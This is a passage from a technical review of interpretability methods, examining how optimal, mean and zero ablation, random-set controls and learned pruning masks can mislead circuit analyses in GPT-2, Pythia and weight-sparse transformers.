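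This is a hidden pathway, and optimal ablation may be more likely than mean ablation to activate one, because it searches for replacement values that lower the loss. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method might elicit mechanisms the model doesn't normally use, but argue that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a sufficiently complex task, because such redundancy would waste capacity. However, GPT-2 small has substantial redundancy on their main example, where backup heads largely compensate when the main name-copying heads are removed.

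Li and Janson also tested whether the constants could make arbitrary circuits work. On the name task, random circuits of 400 to 500 edges had an average loss gap of 2.72 with optimal ablation, compared with 4.53 with mean ablation. A circuit of similar size from their search had a gap of 0.18 with optimal ablation and 0.26 with mean ablation. With optimal ablation, the random circuits' average gap was therefore still about 15 times that of the selected circuit. This rules out the possibility that constants alone can make almost any set of edges produce the behaviour. It doesn't rule out that a search that trains edges and constants together could select a complete alternative pathway, because a random selection of about 1.4% of the edges would rarely include one.

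A more demanding test checks whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) fitted optimal constants jointly for existing circuits, so the constants couldn't influence which components the circuit contained. They separated the prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly from the 0.9% on which it prefers the wrong name. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of correctly answered prompts on which the circuit chose the same name as the model, and the second is the percentage of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced.

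| Circuit for the name task | Mean | Resample | Optimal, fitted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found, 26 heads | 99.5 / 15.2 | 91.2 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 10.0 |
| Removing edges one at a time, 402 edges | 97.3 / 11.8 | 91.5 / 24.8 | 99.7 / 8.1 |
| Ranking edges by gradients, 6,498 edges | 99.1 / 41.7 | 97.8 / 51.4 | 99.8 / 44.0 |
| Training a mask, about 260 edges | 98.3 / 11.4 | 93.7 / 17.6 | 99.2 / 15.2 |

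Optimal constants gave the highest agreement on correctly answered prompts for all four circuits, and also for the four circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested on the Python documentation task. But they did not consistently help the circuits reproduce the full model's errors. With optimal constants, the hand-found circuit gave the right name on 90% of the prompts that the full model got wrong.

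Measuring the loss against the model's own predictions should discourage this, but the model's errors are rare in this task, so they contribute little to the average. They also tend to have small margins. If the model puts 51% on the wrong name and 49% on the right one, and the circuit reverses these figures, the divergence is only about 0.0008. Small margins don't fully explain the result, however, because the hand-found circuit still agreed with the model on 98.4% of correctly answered prompts with equally small margins.

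Zhang and colleagues showed that the missing errors are largely due to omitted components. The constants are not the main cause, since mean ablation misses nearly as many errors. Adding 63 more combinations of attention head and position to the circuit raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% under mean ablation, while agreement on correctly answered prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The hand-found circuit had left out processes that push the model towards the wrong name, and its low average loss had hidden this. Optimal ablation reduces the damage from inserted values, but it can't reveal an omission that has little effect on average loss.

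Their results also bear on the earlier finding that mean-ablating edges can make a circuit's logit difference larger than the full model's. The circuits from the trained mask recovered 149% of the logit difference with mean ablation but 97% with optimal constants. The edges were the same, so the gap came from the inserted values. It is less clear whether the overshoot is an artifact of mean ablation. The circuits may lack components that normally restrain the logit difference, and constants trained to match the full model could have the same effect as those components, for example by increasing the residual stream's norm so that normalisation shrinks every other contribution.

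### Whether the constants should be natural values

Mueller and colleagues note that several researchers prefer to replace a component's output with its output on another input, because the component then only takes values it would really produce. An optimal constant isn't restricted to such values. Fitting a head's constant before the head's output matrix is applied limits the constant's direction but not its size, so it can still be far from anything the head produces.

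Li and Janson don't regard this as a flaw in itself, because they distinguish spoofing from merely going off-distribution. The product example supports them, since natural values double the loss there. The neuron with the changed b supports the opposite view, because the constant that creates the false mechanism lies far outside the component's normal output. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that a constant is harmless. Researchers could also check whether the constants, and the later neurons they affect, stay within their usual ranges. This would catch the changed b, but it would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, as Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways showed.

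Another check is to evaluate the same circuit twice, once with mean constants and once with jointly optimal ones. If it does well both times, its success doesn't depend on training the replacements. If it does well only with the trained constants, either the means were causing spoofing or the trained constants have activated something new, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### The cost of fitting and the method's use since 2024

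Ablating more components means fitting more constants, but this adds little compute, because each training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model however many constants it updates. For a fixed circuit on the name task, Zhang and colleagues needed about 10,700 steps with 16 prompts each. Fitting every component separately can take longer. Mueller and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps for each vector, so fitting all 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small could take 156,000 steps.

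The larger problem is that jointly fitted constants are valid for only one set of ablated components, so a researcher comparing a thousand circuits has to fit a thousand sets of constants. Even in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson cut the training from 10,000 batches to 200 when they evaluated their random circuits, though a smaller check suggested that longer training would have helped these circuits little.

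Larger models make this harder. The benchmark reports separately fitted constants only for GPT-2 small and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, because it excludes methods that took more than a week to run. Uniform gradient sampling ran out of memory on the larger models, even on an 80-gigabyte GPU with one prompt at a time.

Training the constants is more manageable when the set of ablated components follows a simple rule. Li and Janson replaced the output of every attention layer after a chosen depth with a constant, at the last token position only, and trained these constants together. This shows how much of the information needed to predict the next token has already reached that position. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the loss gap fell below 0.01 when they ablated the attention layers after about layer 35. Constants can therefore replace the output of roughly the last dozen attention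 layers at that position with almost no effect on the prediction, provided that the constants are chosen to work together.

Most circuit research has used simpler baselines. Li and Subramani mention optimal ablation but don't use it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which the search produces the circuits, also uses mean ablation. One reason it gives is that replacing outputs with those from a matched prompt can miss components whose output is the same for both prompts in a pair but differs between pairs. Using the same constant for every prompt, whether mean or optimal, removes that information too.

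## Removing dozens or hundreds of attention heads, with random sets for comparison

Refitting constants for every set of components takes a lot of compute, so researchers who remove large groups of heads usually keep a simple baseline and compare the joint effect with that of removing each head alone or removing random heads. Both comparisons help, but neither fully separates lost information from damage caused by the inserted values, and there are fewer suitable random sets as the group grows.

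### What a high or low additivity ratio can mean

The additivity ratio is above one when removing heads together does more damage than the total from removing each head alone. A ratio above one has at least three possible causes.

Backup heads can make removing several heads together more damaging than their individual effects would indicate. If either of two heads can supply the answer, the model loses it only when both are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a milder case in GPT-2 small, where removing the three main name-copying heads together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' individual effects.

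Heads can also interact without backing each other up. Suppose a later head splits its attention between two tokens, and each of two earlier heads adds 2 to the correct token's attention score. The later head then puts 98% of its attention on the correct token. Removing one earlier head reduces this to 88%, and removing both reduces it to 50%. The drop from removing both is 2.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each alone.

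The remaining cause is off-distribution damage. Zeroing 80 independent components in the toy network gave a ratio of 16.8 only because zeroing each one shifted the total in the same direction.

A ratio below one can also have several causes. If one head reads another's output, removing either breaks the chain and removing both does no further damage, so the ratio is 0.5. The ratio can also be low because two effects cancel or because the damage is already near its maximum.

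The way researchers measure damage matters as well. Many use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for small changes is roughly proportional to the squared change in the logits. Suppose removing one head changes the logits by a vector v, removing another changes them by w, and the changes simply add. The ratio is then

|v + w|² / (|v|² + |w|²),

which is 2 if the changes are identical, 1 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. With k heads it can be anything from 0 to k, even if the heads don't interact.

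In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) report such ratios for the chat model Gemma-2-9B-it. They gave it three personas that agree with other people for different reasons, and removed heads one at a time and in groups. For three pairs of heads the ratio was between 1.43 and 1.74, which they call synergy. For three other pairs it was between 0.16 and 0.28, which they call redundancy. All six values are between 0 and 2, so heads that don't interact could have produced any of them.

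"Redundancy" is also a doubtful label for the low ratios, because heads that can replace each other produce high ratios. A ratio below 0.5 means that removing both heads does less damage than removing just one does on average, so the effects must partly cancel.

They also removed the six and the ten heads they ranked highest. The table gives the divergence in each case.

| Persona's reason for agreeing | Six heads: joint / sum of singles | Ratio | Ten heads: joint / sum of singles | Ratio |
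|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping harmony | 0.0057 / 0.0322 | 0.18 | 0.0696 / 0.0723 | 0.96 |
| Winning approval | 0.0023 / 0.0138 | 0.17 | 0.0519 / 0.0350 | 1.48 |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.0041 / 0.0170 | 0.24 | 0.0606 / 0.0479 | 1.27 |

With six heads, a ratio of 1/6 (0.17) means removing all six does about as much damage as removing an average one. Jain and colleagues conclude that the heads compensate for each other when all six are ablated together, but a head whose output is fixed can't compensate for anything.

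Ablating ten heads instead of six multiplied the joint damage by 12 to 22, while the sum of the single-head effects less than tripled. The four extra heads may include backups for the others, or replacing ten heads at once may put the model into an unusual state. The tables compare ablating the ten heads with zeroing a whole layer, and zeroing the layer had 23 to 63 times the effect. Ablating ten random heads would have been a more informative comparison.

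### What random sets can rule out

Removing the same number of heads at random tests whether any set of that size would do similar damage. If it would, the original result provides little information about the chosen heads.

However, the effect of removing heads depends on which layers they are in. A change in an early layer passes through every later one, and removing most of the heads in one layer differs from removing a few in each of many layers. Researchers can allow for this with a layer-matched random set, which has as many heads in each layer as the chosen set does.

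Neither kind of random set matches the chosen heads in output size or direction. In the toy network, mean-ablating k components gives an error of kσ², so two sets with the same number of components produce equal errors only if their outputs vary equally. Later components may also be more sensitive to the directions of the chosen heads' outputs, in which case an error of the same size does more harm. Kousar and Zia's shuffled ablations of image classifiers had the same limitation.

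The difference between the two results is therefore

(extra information lost) + (extra spoofing),

and the second term is zero only if the inserted values do equal harm in both sets. A harmless random set rules out the number of replacements as a sufficient explanation. It doesn't rule out spoofing specific to the chosen heads.

### Removing communities of heads in six models

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used both kinds of random set in an experiment on induction heads. (This is a different Wang from the first author of the name-circuit study.) Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict whatever followed it.

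Wang used only the model's weights to score every pair of heads by how closely the directions one head writes to match those the other reads from, then grouped strongly linked heads into communities. Since the grouping didn't use ablation results, the communities can't look important merely because someone picked heads whose removal does a lot of damage. In GPT-2 small, one of the five communities has 30 heads, including the five with the clearest copying behaviour.

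Each test prompt contains 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can predict the second block well only by copying. The induction gain is

G = (average loss on the first block) − (average loss on the second),

and the share an ablation destroys is 1 − G(ablated)/G(normal). GPT-2 small normally has losses of 12.61 and 0.21, for a gain of 12.40.

Wang used mean ablation, with means taken from the same kind of text as each test. The copying test used repeated random blocks, and the general performance test used ordinary text. Wang also averaged over all token positions, which removes any information about position. The table gives the share of the gain that ablation destroyed, using the median of five draws for each kind of random set.

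| Model | Heads removed | Five induction heads alone | Whole community | Layer-matched random set | Size-matched random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
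| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The results are clearest for the two smaller GPT-2 models. In these, removing a fifth or less of the heads nearly eliminates copying, while removing the same number at random hardly affects it.

Removing random heads from GPT-Neo does nearly as much damage as removing its community. Without the random sets, the community would look even more important than GPT-2 small's. Wang suggests that GPT-Neo is fragile because 43% of the variance in its residual stream lies in a single dimension, and treats the GPT-Neo result as a caveat rather than as evidence.

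In Pythia-160M, removing the layer-matched sets did four times as much damage as removing the size-matched ones, though neither kind contained any heads from the community. This suggests that the damage depends on which layers the heads come from, even when those heads have no special connection to copying.

The first block is another check, because it contains nothing to copy, so any rise in loss there must be general damage. In GPT-2 large, removing the community raised the loss on that block from 12.56 to 14.73. The loss on the second block rose to 15.77, higher than on the first, so the share of copying destroyed exceeded 100%. On ordinary text the loss rose by 4.8, which means the probability the model gave the right token typically fell by a factor of about 120. Either a community that large does far more than copy, or removing it breaks the model, or both.

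But an unchanged first-block loss doesn't show that the model still works normally. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of 10.8, which is lower than the normal 12.6. A model could lose most of its ability to predict language without doing worse on random tokens. Ordinary text is a better test, and removing the community from GPT-2 small raised the loss on it by a moderate 0.51.

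Wang also divided GPT-2 small's community into parts. Removing one head that attends to the previous token destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing 24 others destroyed 13.5%, but removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects is 4.7. If we divide the community into the five induction heads and the other 25, the parts destroy 60.8% and 72.9%, and the whole destroys 94.7%, so the ratio is 0.71. Dividing it into three parts (the induction heads, the previous-token head and the 24 others) gives 1.24. The ratio therefore depends on how the researcher groups the heads, partly because the damage levels off near 100%.

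Wang takes the extra damage from removing the whole set, compared with removing its three parts separately, as evidence of redundancy. That is probably right for the 25 heads. Random sets with the same layer counts destroyed at most 3.5%, so the number of replacements can't explain the 72.9%. But copying relies on attention, where effects can compound without any backup, as in the example with two earlier heads.

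Five random draws are also a small sample. Removing the 24 chosen heads destroyed 13.5% of the gain, and removing a random set destroyed a median of 5.6%, but one random set destroyed 36.1%. A random set also did more damage than the chosen one when Wang ablated neurons in Pythia-160M. Ablating the 300 neurons with the strongest links to the induction heads destroyed 4.2% of the gain, while ablating one random set of 300 destroyed 17.9%. A median over five draws hides such cases, and a larger sample would show how common they are.

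### When the set is too large for a clean control

Pythia-2.8B's community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 of the 32 layers. Removing it destroyed 97.1% of the gain. Removing a size-matched set drawn from the other 581 heads destroyed 2.9%, while removing a layer-matched set destroyed 90.5%. The two controls give very different results, and each is flawed in a different way.

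In a layer where 20 of the 32 heads belong to the community, only 12 don't, so a layer-matched set has to include eight community heads. Over the whole model, each layer-matched set had to include 222 community heads, half of the community. The 90.5% result for layer-matched sets could mean that removing so many heads from those layers stops copying regardless of which heads they are, or that losing half the community is enough to stop it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

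The size-matched set contains no heads from the community, so it can't match the community's distribution across layers. For example, it removes at most 12 heads from a layer where the community has 20. Ablating this set shows that replacing 443 outputs with means doesn't in itself stop copying, which is important for a joint ablation of this size. However, this comparison doesn't test the effect of removing other heads from the layers where the community is concentrated.

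The random sets also overlap heavily. Two sets of 443 heads drawn from the same 581 share about 338 on average, so five draws are little more than one experiment repeated with small changes. Each draw leaves the whole community running along with 138 other heads, so the control now tests whether the community is sufficient for copying when some other heads remain. The low damage is good evidence that it is.

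No random set can match this community's size and layer counts without overlapping it, but a comparison of smaller sets can avoid the overlap. The layer-matched control contains 221 heads from outside the community, and the community has enough heads in every layer to supply 221 with the same layer counts. Removing each set separately would compare equal numbers of heads at equal depths, although it would test only half of the community.

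The same shortage can arise when researchers match the type of component. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set from outside it that had the same numbers of attention heads and MLP layers. They scored the circuit as

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy.

For the two Gemma 2 models, one search method produced circuits that were more than 90% MLP layers. Each model has only 26 MLP layers, and a circuit for a single example has about 23 components. If a task's circuit is close to that size, too few MLP layers remain outside it to form a matching random set.

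Li and Subramani also made a more demanding comparison by removing the circuits for other tasks, using six tasks that included addition, the name task and science questions. Removing circuits of heads and MLP layers usually did more damage than removing random sets. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second search method. For circuits of neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

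Comparing a circuit with random sets can show that it is more important than average, but not that it is important for this task in particular. The circuits of heads and MLP layers overlapped heavily between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers, belonged to all six circuits.

These results came from zero ablation, which could make any set with many MLP layers look generally important. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation, so the zeros are unlikely to be the main reason these sets look important. Removing many MLP layers could still break the model with either baseline. Addition is an exception that counts against a purely general breakdown. Ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the comparison circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

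### Scoring each head after others are gone

Researchers can also remove components one after another, measuring each removal's effect in a model that already lacks the components removed earlier. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) do this in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* to extract a small model for one task. They report that simply deleting everything outside a known circuit gives disastrous results. Their method starts at the last layer, replaces one head at a time, and makes the removal permanent if the divergence from the original model rises by less than a threshold α. They can also remove MLP layers in the same way.

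Each step measures the damage with all earlier removals in place, so after m removals

total divergence < mα.

A method that scores components in the intact model has no such guarantee. The largest reduction they report is 82.77% of the parameters, without retraining.

The extracted model depends on the ablation baseline. With mean ablation, the smaller model still adds each removed component's average output to the residual stream. Zero ablation removes that average too, so more components should exceed the threshold, and the extracted model should usually be larger.

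*Conditional Co-Ablation* also measures heads after others are gone, but compares the result with the intact model. If z stands for the logits, the effect of removing head u when a set S is already missing is

δ(u | S) = z(without S) − z(without S and u).

The score is the average squared size of this change minus the average squared size of the change from removing u in the intact model. A dormant backup scores high because its effect grows when S is removed.

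Both terms in δ(u | S) come from models without S, so it may seem that the disturbance caused by removing S cancels. It cancels completely only if later computation is linear. Let h be the normal residual stream, s the change from removing S, u the head's contribution and f the later computation. Then

f(h − s) − f(h − s − u) ≈ (slope of f at h − s) × u.

The shift s no longer appears as a separate term, but it still determines where the slope is measured. Conditioning holds the shift fixed but doesn't cancel it. Subtracting the intact effect doesn't remove it either, because that effect depends on the slope at h.

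For example, suppose a head adds 1 to an entry of the residual stream and normalisation divides the entry by 10, so the head's effect is 0.1. If removing S reduces the divisor to 8, the effect becomes 0.125 and its square grows by 56%, even though the head is unrelated to S. If every head's effect grew by the same proportion, heads that already had large effects would show the largest increases, and their high rank would reflect general importance rather than backup.

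For the name task, there is good evidence that such shifts don't produce the ranking. The known backups still ranked highly with normalisation held fixed, and under zero, mean, resample and Gaussian replacements. The researchers also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in damage to the task, change in the output and depth. When they removed these sets instead, the ranking separated the backups from other heads with an average score of only 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for the real set (0.5 is chance). This control is stricter than matching only the number of heads, because it also matches how strongly the removal disturbs the model.

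Another experiment tested directly whether the backups compensate. The researchers removed the three main heads and held the known backups at their outputs from the normal run. The right name's advantage fell by a further 0.57 logits, so the backups' change in output had been making up for part of the loss. A joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects isn't enough to establish compensation.

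All these checks involve removing three heads, so the model's state is still fairly close to normal when the researchers measure the others. In the extraction method, the shift from normal grows with every accepted removal. The method works backwards from the last layer, so the model may already have lost most of its later heads when the earliest layers are tested.

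## Pruned sparse transformers: circuits that joint ablation makes look too good

Removing a large group of heads can make those heads look more important than they are. But when an algorithm searches for the smallest set of components that still performs a task, the removed components can look less important than they are, because the search can pick ablations that happen to help performance. The best-documented case involves transformers that researchers designed to be easy to interpret.

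### Sparse weights and learned masks

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons and lets a person trace the connections one by one.

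They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and pruned the model separately for each task. They pruned units called nodes, each of which is a single neuron, a single number in an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a single entry of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes.

The pruning algorithm gives every node a trainable number. If the number is positive, the node runs normally. Otherwise the algorithm replaces the node's output with its mean over the pretraining data, at every token position. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

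task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c is the price of keeping a node. The switch between "kept" and "ablated" is a sudden jump with no useful slope, so the algorithm substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. It then adjusts the size of the circuit until the loss just reaches a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. Gao and colleagues ran 256 prunings with different settings for each combination of model and task.

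The resulting circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense models with comparable pretraining loss. The quotation-mark circuit needs only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

### The original checks

Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient and necessary. A circuit could still reach the target loss after they mean-ablated everything outside it, so it was sufficient by that standard. Ablating only the circuit's few nodes severely damaged the model's performance on the task, which suggests that those nodes were also necessary.

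They also used one circuit to predict mistakes by the unpruned model. The circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens. If the full model does the same, a long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. This is better evidence than a low loss after pruning, because it doesn't depend on ablation.

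Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method from Redwood Research, requires that one can replace an irrelevant node's output with any value it takes on pretraining data. In early experiments this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and the circuits don't fully pass. But Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because moving off-distribution should harm performance much more often than it helps.

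That is probably true of a random ablation, but the pruning algorithm doesn't choose at random. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to keep 10 nodes out of 1,000, and training favours those with a low loss. Even if helpful ablations are very rare, the search may find one.

### Circuits for things the model doesn't do

Drori (2026) tested this possibility in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, partly because earlier work had used masks to make networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. Drori trained four two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, with a residual stream of 128 entries. The other three were sparse, with residual streams of 1,024 to 4,096 entries and between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero. The pruning method closely followed the original but used zero ablation.

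There were three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" after a clause such as "when leo ran to the beach"
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"
- choosing a full stop or a question mark.

The main result largely held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. However, the sparse models were 8 to 32 times as wide as the dense one, so the search had many more nodes to choose from, which could explain some of their advantage.

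Drori then changed the first task so that the correct continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". There is no reason the model would have learned this rule. But pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

The threefold difference is some evidence that pruning responds to what the model has learned. But a circuit of 30 nodes is still small, and a researcher who saw only its size and loss could easily mistake it for a real finding. Measuring the loss against the full model's predictions, as Li and Janson do, would reveal the problem with the nonsense circuit, because the full model doesn't predict "when" there, but it wouldn't reveal a circuit that produces the model's usual answers by a different mechanism.

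Drori found circuits of that kind too. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit for the real pronoun task had lost all of that head's query and key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the whole prompt transmits little except the name's gender. The circuit therefore leaves out how the full model finds the name.

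Mean ablation could have the same effect, because freezing every query and key node of a head at a value that is the same at all positions gives every token the same attention score. The bracket-counting circuit also contains a head that attends almost uniformly, but the unpruned model's errors on long lists suggest that it really does average. The pruned circuit alone wouldn't show whether the uniform attention came from the original model or from the ablation.

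Some nodes changed their role as well. In one circuit for the punctuation task, a node distinguished questions from statements and lowered the logit of the question mark. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Another node's activation at the last token depended on the gender of the first name only after pruning. A third node's activation was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the full one. This last change is less serious, because the node may distinguish the same two groups in both models, and pruning may have removed a contribution common to all names.

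### A hundred prunings of one model

The two-name task allowed a test on new inputs. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender, which is the correct rule, or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender.

The full model, with 3,072 entries in its residual stream, gave the right pronoun 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it must rely mainly on the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits whose loss was below 0.15. Many of these had evidently adopted the wrong rule, because they gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender prompts. Some of the others generalised well.

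The pruning prompts never distinguished the rules, so the search could not determine which was right. Including same-gender pairs would probably eliminate this particular failure, but anyone who prunes a model on a narrow task faces the same problem, usually without knowing which alternative rules fit. The spread between runs is also informative, because if two circuits disagree on almost every new prompt, at most one of them can describe the model's behaviour there.

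### How a search can choose ablations that cancel

A commenter on Drori's post who works on decomposing model parameters reported similar problems and proposed an explanation. In a large network, a search can ablate nodes that all matter individually but whose effects cancel, and so get almost any desired output from very few nodes.

For example, let g be 1 for a female name and −1 for a male name, with equal numbers of each. Suppose three nodes contribute 6g, −6g and 2g to the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". All three contributions average zero, so zero and mean ablation are identical.

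| Contributions ablated | Logit of "she" minus "he" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2g | Right |
| 6g | −4g | Wrong |
| −6g | 8g | Right, with a larger margin |
| 6g and −6g | 2g | Same as the full model |
| 2g | 0 | No preference |
| 6g and 2g | −6g | Wrong, with a large margin |

A search for the smallest circuit would keep only the node that contributes 2g. This circuit passes both original checks, because it reproduces the full model's output on its own and removing it leaves the model with no preference. But ablating only the omitted 6g node reverses every answer. If the two large contributions cancel only on the prompts used for pruning, the circuit will fail on other prompts.

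The last row corresponds to the nonsense task. If a researcher rewarded the circuit for choosing "he" after female names, the search could keep only the −6g node and succeed every time. The example also shows how ablation can give a node a new role. A later neuron that reads the sum of the two large contributions normally receives zero, but it detects gender once one of them is removed.

Every contribution in the example is real, and the errors come from treating a selected part of the sum as the whole computation. Better replacement values wouldn't solve this, because the example is linear and no later component is responding strangely to an unfamiliar state. In a real transformer, the search can also exploit nonlinear responses to unfamiliar states, including hidden pathways.

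This suggests a different reading of one result in the original paper, where Gao and colleagues found that learned masks gave far smaller circuits at every loss than simply ranking nodes by gradient attribution. They took this as a sign of better pruning, which may explain much of the difference. But training all the masks together gives more opportunity to find cancelling ablations than ranking each node separately, so some of the advantage may be spurious. Drori likewise expects attribution graphs, whose pruning doesn't directly minimise the final loss, to be more faithful, but hasn't tested this.

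### Freezing the normalisation scales

Pruning can also exploit the final normalisation layer. Drori found that the residual stream entering this layer was smaller in pruned models, so the layer magnified the surviving contributions, as in the toy network. A few nodes can then appear to do what normally takes many nodes.

The same effect could turn a minor mechanism into the main one. In the two-name task, the full model's success rates of 89% and 81% correspond to log-odds of about 2.09 and 1.45. If the two rules contributed additively, the first name would supply about 1.77 and the second 0.32. A circuit that used only the second name would have to magnify its contribution nearly six times to reach a loss of 0.15. This is only an illustration, since average success rates hide differences between prompts, but it shows how the wrong rule could come from a real mechanism in the model and still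 describe the model poorly.

To prevent the magnification, Drori ran the full model on each batch, saved the divisors of its normalisation layers, and used them in the pruned model. With these frozen scales, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss. They also generalised better to same-gender prompts in the 3,072-wide model but worse in the 1,024-wide model, which surprised Drori.

The increase in size is good evidence that magnification had been helping the smaller circuits. The mixed results on new prompts are harder to interpret. All 100 runs for a model and task used the same pruning settings, which came from a single search, so the runs aren't fully independent. One model may have gotten better settings than the other by chance. Cancellation is also still possible with frozen scales. Drori still considers freezing the right choice in principle, but not a complete solution.

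The original procedure has another source of magnification that freezing wouldn't remove. After pruning, Gao and colleagues fit a scale and an offset to the circuit's final logits, because the pruned models are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is justified. Suppose a circuit favours the right answer by only 0.1 logits on every prompt. Its loss on a two-way choice is 0.64, close to the loss from guessing. Multiplying the logits by 20 reduces the loss to 0.13, which meets the target even though the circuit contains no more information than before.

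### Whether to use zeros or means

Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss. A commenter who seems to have been involved in the original work (they mention "our experiments") was surprised by this and said they had generally found the opposite. Neither the post nor the comment resolves the disagreement.

Mean and zero ablation help a small circuit in different ways, so the answer may depend on the model. With mean ablation, the circuit doesn't need extra nodes to supply constant signals. With zero ablation, it can benefit more from magnification, at least under RMSNorm, which the original models use. The models also differed in depth and training data, and any of these differences could have affected the comparison.

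Drori later had doubts about using zeros. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although even the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes, more than three times as many as the nonsense circuit found with zeros. It would be useful to measure how many nodes the nonsense task needs under mean ablation, since a large increase would suggest that mean ablation leaves less room for false circuits. More generally, the baseline that gives the smallest circuit can also be the easiest to exploit.

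To check directly for missing components, Drori also ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was ablated alone, and counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But the missing nodes often had dense activations with no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects that they mainly keep the model's internal states on-distribution, much as a constant offset would. If so, a circuit could leave them out and still explain the task.

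This can't be the full explanation if the nodes are exactly constant, because Drori also saw such nodes under mean ablation, and replacing a constant with its mean changes nothing. So the nodes must vary in some way that matters. They could regulate the scale of the residual stream, or they could be pairs like the 6g and −6g nodes, which matter individually but not together. In the second case, their absence would be a real omission.

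### Responses and later tests

The commenter who disagreed about zero ablation called the evidence of changed nodes and attention patterns "very crisp", but was surprised by the normalisation results and wanted to see them repeated in models trained without normalisation. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes the circuits as validated "with considerable rigor". Drori's results show that small size, readable nodes and low loss are not enough to establish that a circuit is faithful. They don't show that the published Python circuits are wrong, because they come from other models and tasks and mostly use a different baseline. They also don't count against sparse training itself, but they leave open whether sparse models would still have much smaller circuits under a stricter pruning method.

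Later work still tests circuits for both sufficiency and necessity, and the two tests can disagree. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examined circuits for 16 story prompts. Circuits of 20 neurons had an average faithfulness of 1.01, and 14 of the 16 scored at least 0.95. Ablating the circuit reduced the probability of the right token to a fifth or less for only 11 prompts. For some of the others, the token kept much of its original probability, which suggests that redundant pathways support the same answer.

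In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix of an existing model as a product of two sparse matrices, which avoids training a sparse model. They rank the resulting units by attribution, keep the top k, and test on separate prompts both what the circuit can do alone and what the model loses without it. Because the ranking is fixed in advance, the method has less freedom than a learned mask to select ablations that cancel each other. They use mean ablation for the main comparisons and repeat part of the evaluation with zero ablation.

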